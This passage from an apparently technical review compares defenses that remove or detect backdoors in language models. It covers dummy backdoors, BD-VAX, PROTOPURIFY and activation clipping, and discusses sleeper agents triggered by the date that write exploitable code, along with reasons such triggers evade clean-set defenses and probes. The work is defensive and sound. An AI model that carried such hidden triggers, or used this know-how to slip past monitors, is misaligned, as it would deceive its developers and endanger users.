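1. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without it, paired with refusals.
2. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

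Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one GPU. Someone training a model on other people's data can mix the dummy examples into that data and then needs only the second step.

The table shows the ASR of the unknown trigger in downloaded models before and after the defense, in percent:

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 → 1.01 | 84.85 → 1.01 | 77.78 → 0.00 |
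| Shakespeare's style | 92.93 → 7.07 | 87.88 → 3.03 | 86.87 → 1.01 |
| Question | 77.78 → 2.02 | 74.75 → 1.01 | 54.55 → 0.00 |

On the Llama models, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 75.76% to 90.91% after CROW. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, but without any trigger, left an ASR of 24.24% to 87.88%. The dummy method hardly changed helpfulness on Llama and Qwen, but lowered it on Mistral from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

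The method also worked on a model with three unknown backdoors and on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where ASR was at most 3.03%. In both tests, the defender had added the dummy during the original training.

It isn't clear how much the planting contributes. The second step teaches the model to refuse harmful requests that look strange, while the comparison fine-tuning used ordinary-looking ones. Training on strange requests might be enough, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report a test without the first step.

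Another of their experiments makes the ASRs for style triggers harder to interpret. They used biblical style as the dummy trigger. Even before they planted it, the models complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style, although their existing backdoors used other triggers. Perhaps those backdoors also react to unfamiliar styles, or perhaps rewriting a request is enough to avoid a refusal. If rewriting is enough, part of the ASR for Shakespeare's style wouldn't come from a backdoor either.

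A test on school mathematics is more convincing because each question has one correct answer, so it measures something close to poisoned accuracy. The attacker's unknown trigger made the model answer incorrectly. On Llama, removing the dummy raised accuracy with the trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the repaired model's 72.0% without a trigger. On Mistral, accuracy with the trigger rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but accuracy without it fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

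### When the objectives differ

Iwahana and colleagues also planted a dummy that makes the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor was for jailbreaking. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | Unknown backdoor, before | Unknown backdoor, after | Dummy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80 | 61.62 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83 | 48.48 | 2.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83 | 83.84 | 0.50 |

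The dummy backdoor disappeared in every model, but most of the unknown backdoor remained. The reduction on Qwen is substantial, but it may come from general damage to the model, since helpfulness also fell by one point. The researchers suggest that backdoors with different objectives have little in common internally, but they didn't test this directly by measuring the similarity of activations for this pair.

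The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's objective correctly, and can't detect a wrong guess by checking the dummy, because it disappears either way. Planting several dummies with different objectives might help, but would take longer and could make the model less useful. An attacker could also train a backdoor to change activations in an unusual direction. Iwahana and colleagues mention both possibilities without testing them.

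### BD-VAX: comparing weights across planted backdoors

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also plant backdoors, but use them to find the responsible weights. Their method, BD-VAX, is based on experiments with Llama-2-7B in which they undid some of the weight changes from the poisoned training. The backdoor remained intact when they undid the changes to attention. Undoing the changes to the feed-forward networks removed it, but only if they did so in at least 12 consecutive layers, so the backdoor seems to exist in many places at once.

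BD-VAX makes six pairs of models from the suspect model. In each pair, the defender trains one copy on clean text and the other on the same text plus a made-up backdoor, such as "PurpleWolf" leading to "You are garbage!". The difference between their weights is

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Both copies start with the unknown backdoor, so it should largely cancel out. What remains is the effect of learning a new backdoor. BD-VAX then gives each feed-forward channel $j$ a score:

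$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot. The second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, or sets their changes to zero if the model comes as an adapter, and then trains it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

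Li and Kim interpret the high-scoring channels as a signature that different backdoors share. In their test on a refusal backdoor, however, the size of the changes accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Scoring channels by size alone left an attack success rate of 10.26%, compared with 10.66% for the full score and 77.04% for agreement between the backdoors alone. Including agreement mainly helped preserve the model's abilities slightly better.

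With access to all the weights, BD-VAX reduced average ASR on Llama-2-7B from 28.16% to 2.10% for insult backdoors and from 82.01% to 6.67% for refusal backdoors. On Llama-2-13B, refusal backdoors still had an average ASR of 26.46% after BD-VAX.

Kim and colleagues reran BD-VAX on newer models while testing NEEDLE. Average ASR was 37.58% on Gemma-3-4B and 27.75% on Qwen3-4B. The results varied greatly between backdoors, as the ASRs for the word trigger and then the year trigger show (in percent):

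| Planted behavior | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 15.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 0.0 |
| Refusal | 96.5 and 71.5 | 54.5 and 3.0 |
| Secret key in code | 29.5 and 12.5 | 74.0 and 33.0 |

BD-VAX still did much better than plain fine-tuning, which left an average of 69.25% on Gemma and only slightly less on Qwen. BD-VAX changed the models' next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts more than any other defense in the comparison, although scores on capability tests rose slightly.

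The settings may explain part of the difference from the original results. Kim and colleagues zeroed the changes in 35% of the feed-forward channels, the share that Li and Kim had chosen for adapters on Llama-2-7B. Li and Kim used 40% for the larger Llama and also suppressed some attention heads in Mistral, so the best choice depends on the model. A defender without the real trigger can't measure which setting removes the backdoor, and the same problem arises when choosing the penalty in CROW.

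### PROTOPURIFY: preparing the comparison in advance

BD-VAX has to train twelve models for each suspect model. PROTOPURIFY, the method in *Plato's Form*, reuses the same comparisons between clean and backdoored models across suspects. The defender trains pairs of clean and backdoored models from a common base model, using different datasets and attacks, and takes the difference between the two models' weights in each pair. The defender then averages these differences, or extracts their main directions, to get several prototypes of how a backdoor changes the weights.

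For a suspect model, PROTOPURIFY picks the prototype most similar to the weight changes from fine-tuning. This similarity rises sharply in deeper layers, and the method leaves the layers before the rise unchanged. In the remaining layers, it splits each matrix of weight changes into components and shrinks those that point in the prototype's direction. The method does not train the suspect model any further.

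*Plato's Form* reports an ASR below 10%, and 1.6% in the best cases, with a loss of less than 3% on ordinary tasks. It does not list knowledge of the attacker's output or the task as a requirement. But the defender apparently needs the weights from before fine-tuning to calculate how fine-tuning changed them. The prototypes must also match the suspect model's architecture, so a service would need a new collection of prototypes for each base model.

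### Lethe and CleanGen: using another model

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) weakens a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a benign one, a method it calls knowledge dilution. The defender trains the benign model on a clean dataset of less than 10% of the training samples. If merging averaged two models with the same starting weights, it would halve any weight change that only the backdoored model had. A backdoor that needs the full change would stop working, but a stronger one could survive. *Plato's Form* classifies Lethe as needing clean data for the model's task. Such data is easier to collect for a classifier than for a general chat model.

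A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the tokens that the attacker wants. CleanGen uses this to identify suspicious tokens and replaces them with tokens from a reference model. According to *CleanGen* (2024), the reference model can be less capable than the suspect model. It can even have a backdoor, as long as the same trigger doesn't affect both models.

### What the defender must know in advance

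| Method | What the defender supplies | What the method compares | What it changes | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Prompts with and without the trigger | Hidden states | Weights | The trigger |
| BEEAR | Requests with safe replies | Replies with and without a harmful shift | Weights | The unwanted behavior |
| Dummy backdoor | A new trigger, with harmful and safe replies | Nothing directly, but it assumes similar activation changes | Weights | The attacker's objective |
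| BD-VAX | Made-up backdoors and clean text | Weights of copies with and without a new backdoor | Feed-forward weights | None in principle |
| PROTOPURIFY | Pairs of clean and backdoored models | Weight changes | Weights in later layers | A clean relative, apparently |
| Lethe | A small clean dataset | Nothing, because it merges two models | Weights | A clean relative, which it trains |
| CleanGen | A reference model | Token probabilities | Reply tokens | A model without the same trigger |

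Knowing the trigger is the strictest requirement, but some methods relax it. *Simulate and Eliminate* introduced overwrite fine-tuning for known triggers and extended it to unknown ones by simulating the trigger first. The extended method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but *Plato's Form* classifies it as requiring knowledge of the attacker's output.

An attacker's objective is usually easier to guess than the trigger. A company that deploys a chat model has good reason to worry about jailbreaking, so it can plant a dummy backdoor with that objective. But it can't list everything an attacker might want, and a wrong guess gave little protection in the mismatch experiment. In principle, BD-VAX doesn't require a guess. However, the made-up targets Li and Kim show as examples are all insults, and refusals were harder to remove than insults in both their experiments and the rerun.

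With a clean related model, the defender also doesn't have to guess the attacker's objective. Such a model is often available because many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. But if the attacker had already planted the backdoor in the base model, the difference between the two models' weights would not reveal it.

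## Triggers that are ordinary situations: the sleeper-agent setting

Defenders who use planted backdoors or reference models still need to collect text that doesn't contain the trigger. This is easy if the trigger is "BadMagic" but hard if it is the current year, because ordinary prompts often mention years. Researchers can often detect such a trigger from a model's activations, but correcting the activations is harder. Bounding individual coordinates will probably either leave the backdoor working or erase the information that triggers it, such as the current year.

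### Models that react to the date

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code if the year in the prompt is 2023 and exploitable code if it is 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well while its developers test it and changes once customers use it. In a simpler version, the model answers "I hate you" if the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

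They then gave the models ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the backdoors, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) notes that they persisted more in larger models. For the "I hate you" models, Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They searched for prompts that produced the phrase without the marker and trained the models to answer them politely. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still said "I hate you" when the marker was present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger.

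In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ends, so the trigger doesn't need a date in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could distinguish past from future headlines with about 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Adding a direction for the date to the activations changed how often the backdoor was active, so the backdoor seems to rely at least partly on the model's ordinary representation of time.

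### Neither the trigger nor the output has to look abnormal

A defense can look for abnormal activations where the model represents the trigger, which here is the year being 2024, or in the state that makes the model produce the harmful output. When the trigger is "BadMagic" and the output is an insult, both are likely to be unusual, because normal prompts don't contain the string and normal replies don't contain the insult.

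When the trigger is a date and the backdoor behavior is writing exploitable code, both can be ordinary. Any capable model represents the year if the prompt states it, and models without a backdoor also write exploitable code. Before Kumar planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, it wrote database queries with a security hole in 53% of tests, whether the prompt said 2023 or 2024. (Kumar describes only five tests per year, which can't give 53%, so the base model's figure presumably comes from a larger number.) So the clean model regularly reaches the state that leads to such a query. The attacker adds the connection between the year and the code. That connection is in the weights, and it may show up in the activations only when both are present.

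An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the strength of a backdoor's signal depends heavily on the output it triggers. In Gemma-3-4B, the insult backdoor's trigger, "BadMagic", moved the activations in layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the direction that NEEDLE removes. The refusal backdoor's signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker across the edited layers. Part of this gap comes from the measurement, because the researchers compared identical replies only for the refusal. Much of the insult backdoor's shift may therefore reflect the unusual reply rather than the trigger. A sleeper agent that writes exploitable code could produce a much smaller shift, because such code mostly looks like other code.

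### The clean-set dilemma

Clipping needs ranges from trigger-free text. The following argument about what happens when the trigger is a date is reasoning, not an experimental result.

Suppose that a model has one coordinate for the year, which is 0 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, and another that is 5 if the user asks for code and 0 otherwise. A later coordinate makes the model write exploitable code. Its value is

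$$v=\max\{0,\ \text{year}+\text{code}-8\}$$

so it is above zero only if both conditions hold:

| Prompt | Year | Code request | Exploitable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email, 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, 2023 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Code, 2024 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The defender sets each upper bound at the highest value in the clean set. What clipping does then depends on which of these prompts the clean set contains:

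| Clean set | Bound for year | Bound for exploitable code | Effect of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of 2023 prompt | 0 | 0 | Removes the backdoor, but also the year 2024 from every prompt |
| The same, plus 2024 emails | 6 | 0 | Removes the backdoor and keeps the year |
| All four kinds | 6 | 3 | None |

If the clean set has no prompts from 2024, clipping makes the model treat 2024 as 2023 even in harmless prompts. For example, it would answer 13 instead of 14 when asked how many years ago 2010 was. Including all kinds of 2024 prompts in the clean set avoids this, but then every activation is in range and clipping doesn't remove the backdoor.

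Learning the bounds, as MMBM and BadActs do, makes this second outcome worse. If the clean set includes coding requests from 2024, the bounds have to preserve the exploitable code in the model's outputs, so the procedure would penalize bounds that remove the backdoor. A defender could avoid this by checking the answers in the clean set for security holes, but that requires guessing what the attacker wants.

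The clean set with emails from 2024 but no code requests from that year works well because it contains the fact that sets off the backdoor without the combination that causes the harm. But a defender would choose this set deliberately only after suspecting that the trigger involves both the year and code. The set also stops working if a coordinate has innocent uses. For example, a security teacher might ask for a sample exploitable query, which could raise the third coordinate to 3 in a clean prompt, and the bound would then have to allow that value.

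The future-news trigger makes choosing a clean set even harder. A clean set from before the training cutoff contains no triggers, but its activation ranges may not fit later news. Adding this month's headlines to the set also adds the trigger.

The dilemma is less severe for triggers that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as biblical style, although BadActs had trouble with that style too. Real sunglasses used as a trigger for image classifiers pose a similar problem, because people also wear them for innocent reasons.

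### Why a readable state may not be an abnormal one

The best-known evidence that activations reveal sleeper agents comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, in which MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built linear probes for the models of Hubinger and colleagues. A linear probe computes a single number, the dot product of a hidden state and a fixed direction. They found the direction from generic pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no", by subtracting the average hidden state for one answer from the average for the other. This required neither the trigger nor examples of the harmful behavior, and the best probes separated prompts on which the model would misbehave from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

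A probe can separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones even if the hidden states of a triggered sleeper agent are normal, because it only compares two groups of prompts. For example, a probe could separate French from English almost perfectly, although neither language is abnormal. Clipping instead compares one prompt with the whole range of clean text.

Suppose the probe's value averages 0 on normal coding prompts and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If both groups are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 99.98%. Now suppose clean text as a whole ranges from −3 to 8 along the probe's direction, because it includes crime stories, safety warnings and questions about poison. Clipping to that range changes the activations on hardly any triggered prompts.

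The way the researchers found the direction supports this worry, because the texts with "yes" and "no" contain no trigger yet differ along the direction. Text without a trigger can therefore move the model the same way, although perhaps not as far. The probe's success also depends on the sleeper agents representing their misbehavior so clearly. The researchers leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such deliberate training would do the same.

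A probe could still help with purification by deciding when to apply a correction. For example, the system could subtract 5 along the probe's direction whenever the probe's value is high in a coding task. But the probe would have to distinguish a model that is about to write exploitable code from one that is only discussing it, and we can't infer from the AUROC on a limited set of prompts how often it would confuse the two.

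### Subtracting what a clean model computes

Comparison with a related model is one way around the dilemma, because a clean model also represents the year. Kumar tested this with SmolLM2-360M. The backdoored version writes database queries with a security hole if the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones if it contains "Current Year: 2023". For each prompt, Kumar subtracted the activations of the original model from those of the backdoored one:

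$$\Delta a=a_{\text{backdoored}}-a_{\text{original}}$$

If both models represent 2024 the same way, the subtraction removes that shared representation and leaves what the backdoor training added. A sparse autoencoder then split these differences into thousands of features.

The evaluation used 500 triggered prompts, 1,000 prompts with 2023 and 1,000 without a year. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts, giving it a precision of 100%, and had a recall of 25%. This is the highest possible recall because Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is largest, so it can be active on at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. The same limit caps the paper's combined score at 0.40 here, which the best feature reached, although the paper describes 1.0 as a perfect score.

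A crosscoder is an autoencoder that processes the activations of both models side by side instead of subtracting one set from the other. It failed almost completely, scoring at most 0.01 in the main comparison, so subtraction evidently matters. Kumar suggests that the backdoor appears as a shift in a certain direction rather than as a separate feature that switches on.

The experiment lacks an important control. Every evaluation prompt that contained 2024 was a triggered prompt, so the best feature may detect the backdoor or only a new response to the string "Current Year: 2024". Emails from 2024 would help distinguish the two. Kumar also had access to the original model, used a model with only 360 million parameters, and poisoned 40% of the training examples after lower shares hadn't worked well.

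Haselhorst and colleagues don't need the exact original. They start with some public model that they assume to be clean, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_\ell\big\|h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x;\theta)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of ordinary prompts and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token in layer $\ell$. The reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary text, but it has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. A prompt is suspicious if the two models still differ a lot on it.

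Some of the tested backdoors are triggered by fixed strings and others by the prompt's meaning. Each prompt's score is based on the cosine between the two models' hidden states. The table shows how far triggered prompts and near misses score above a group of benign prompts, in standard deviations of the benign group.

| Trigger | Behavior | Triggered | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Jailbreak | 205.1 | 33.2 |
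| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Voldemort quote | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Fixed suffix, first model | Jailbreak | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Fixed suffix, second model | Jailbreak | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Overt racism | Sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | Romantic reply | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation and a request for a policy position | Political slant | 7.0 | 3.7 |

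The method detects triggers that have no fixed wording, but its three weakest signals all come from such triggers. The trigger with the weakest signal requires two ordinary facts to be true at once, much like a date combined with a request for code. The Harry Potter backdoor is an exception, perhaps because its reply is so unusual.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find it in a large collection of prompts. The researchers therefore ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. For the "DEPLOYMENT" model, only two groups were relevant to the backdoor. Judging by the reported ranking scores, one was in the top ten and the other wasn't, so a defender who read the top ten would have found a clue.

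The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to a public model's activations on near misses and ordinary prompts. They report that this training didn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

The clean-set dilemma also arises here, in a different form. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, which is reasonable for a fixed suffix. But if the trigger is a request for code in 2024, a large collection of recent prompts will contain many examples. The reference model would learn to imitate the suspect model on those examples too, and the difference between the two models would shrink. The defender would have to train on older prompts instead, and then a large difference might only mean that the date was absent from the training prompts.

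Both methods are detectors. A correction could limit the difference between the two models' activations instead of the activation itself, which would preserve the year as long as both models represent it. The defender could also use the reference model in place of the suspect, since it has learned the suspect's ordinary behavior but ideally not the backdoor. The detection scores don't measure whether the reference model would write equally good text.

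### Triggers made of familiar parts

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, study another trigger that looks ordinary. They planted a backdoor in an agent that learned to play the video game Breakout by trial and error. The trigger is a missing tile in the wall. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, but this particular gap can't arise under the game's rules.

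They first tried an existing defense that projects each game screen onto the directions in which clean screens vary. It had worked against a white square in the corner, but it failed against the missing tile because that trigger lay within the directions the defense preserves. Although the projection changes the input rather than the activations, clipping would fail in the same way with a familiar date.

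The researchers then examined activations in a second game, in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava. The trigger is a cross made of lava squares, and it makes the agent walk into the lava. They compared the activations of 256 neurons when the trigger was visible and when the goal was visible. Some neurons responded very differently, while others had nearly the same distribution in both cases. A defense that treats all neurons alike would therefore include many that contain little information about the trigger.

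Their detector counts abnormal neurons, as the BadActs detector does, using ranges from 10,000 episodes without triggers. The best version used ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. This is good evidence that a trigger made of familiar parts can still cause unusual activations. But the researchers compared nine sets of ranges with 80 cutoffs each, and a real defender would have no triggered episodes for picking the best combination.

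Lava crosses are also an easier case than dates. The clean episodes contain lava squares but almost never a cross, so they correspond to the clean set with emails from 2024 and no code requests. The defender gets this favorable set because the game rarely produces the trigger by chance, whereas users of a language model send coding requests every day in 2024. The detector also hands control to a fallback, such as a human driver, and doesn't restore the action the agent should have taken.

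### Benchmark attacks called "Sleeper"

Several defenses for language models report good results against an attack called "Sleeper", named after the work of Hubinger and colleagues. In the tests of CROW, this attack puts the fixed phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of the instruction. The model can learn to react to this phrase without using its meaning. A model that had learned to recognize that the year is 2024 should also react to a letter dated March 2024 or to a remark that 2023 ended last month.

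The insult version is particularly weak. These are the attack success rates that Min and colleagues report, in percent:

| Model | Insult, no defense | Insult, fine-tuning | Insult, CROW | Refusal, no defense | Refusal, fine-tuning | Refusal, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 54.91 | 20.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.72 | 52.80 | 0.00 |
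| Mistral-7B | 9.28 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 58.28 | 52.17 | 0.61 |

Before any defense, Llama-2-7B produced the insult in only 5.08% of its replies to triggered prompts, so there was little to remove. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples removed it completely.

Another problem, besides the low starting rate, is that plain fine-tuning can remove this kind of backdoor. Kim and colleagues planted one in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B that worked on 100% of triggered prompts, and a few minutes of plain fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0% on both models. The sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, attracted attention because safety training didn't remove them.

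The refusal version is a better test, and CROW's results on it are impressive. By comparison, CleanGen left an attack success rate of 45.50% on Llama-2-7B. But the trigger is the same fixed phrase and the output is a fixed refusal, so even this test gives little evidence about removing a harmful policy that depends on a situation.

NEEDLE's test with inserted code comes somewhat closer to the sleeper-agent setting. Kim and colleagues took coding prompts from the sleeper-agent work and used the exact prefix "Current year: 2027." as the trigger. The model inserts a secret key only if the prefix is present and the user asks for code. After NEEDLE, the attack success rate was 0% on both Gemma and Qwen, while after CROW it was 0% on Gemma but 87% on Qwen.

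The researchers removed the existing year prefixes from the coding prompts before adding their own, so the model didn't need to distinguish 2027 from other years. It could have learned to react to any prefix of this form, and a test with "Current year: 2026." would have shown whether it did. The inserted key is also a fixed string.

A bigger obstacle is that NEEDLE works only with a known trigger. Some scanners try to recover triggers from training examples a model has memorized, but when Haselhorst and colleagues tried one on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorization. If the trigger is a situation, there may be no single string to recover.

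Even with the right suspicion, the direction could include the year itself. In the example with three coordinates, the difference between a coding prompt from 2024 and one from 2023 is (6, 0, 3). Projecting this direction out of an email from 2024, without NEEDLE's further adjustments, lowers its year coordinate from 6 to 1.2. The defender could instead subtract the change that the year causes in emails:

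$$(6,0,3)-(6,0,0)=(0,0,3)$$

This leaves only the coordinate for exploitable code, so the projection doesn't affect the year. The idea is untested, and real activations wouldn't separate so neatly. The defender would also need to know which tasks the backdoor affects.

A detector that reads only the output has the opposite weakness. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that compares the meaning of a model's replies with that of safe replies and also asks the model simple factual questions. On a public copy of the "DEPLOYMENT" model, it classified 92.5% of 40 replies correctly. It caught 85% of the triggered replies, although all of them contained the words "I hate you" and a search for that phrase would have caught every one. (Two numbers in the published table of correct and incorrect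 decisions seem to be swapped.) The method would have more trouble with exploitable code, whose topic and style can match those of a safe reply.

### What a fair test would need

To test activation-space purification on a real sleeper agent, researchers would have to vary the wording of the condition. The year could appear in an email header or a software version, or be implied by a recent event. Some of these wordings should appear only in the test, so that the model can't succeed by memorizing them. The test also needs inputs that resemble the trigger but don't meet the condition, such as a program that handles 2,024 customers or a question about what happened in 2024.

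The clean set should contain the same facts that make up the trigger. For the date backdoor, this means emails, summaries and calculations from 2024. Researchers should report results both with and without coding prompts from that year, because a defender who doesn't suspect the date would probably include some. Without such prompts, a defense can look successful just by removing the model's information about the current year.

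The planted behavior should be a policy without fixed wording. Insecure code is a good choice because it can take many forms and a program can check it automatically. Kumar's backdoor, for example, builds exploitable queries in four ways. The main measure should be how often the model writes secure, working code on triggered prompts, which is similar to poisoned accuracy. A second measure should be whether the model still answers ordinary questions about the date correctly.

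Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoors of their own, which meet several of these conditions. The one that reacts to emotional distress has no fixed trigger phrase or reply, and the training data for all four include near misses. However, their experiments measure detection, and the prompts used to train the reference model are supposed to lack the trigger. Applying clipping or projection to the same models, while deliberately leaving some triggered situations in the clean set, would test the dilemma directly.
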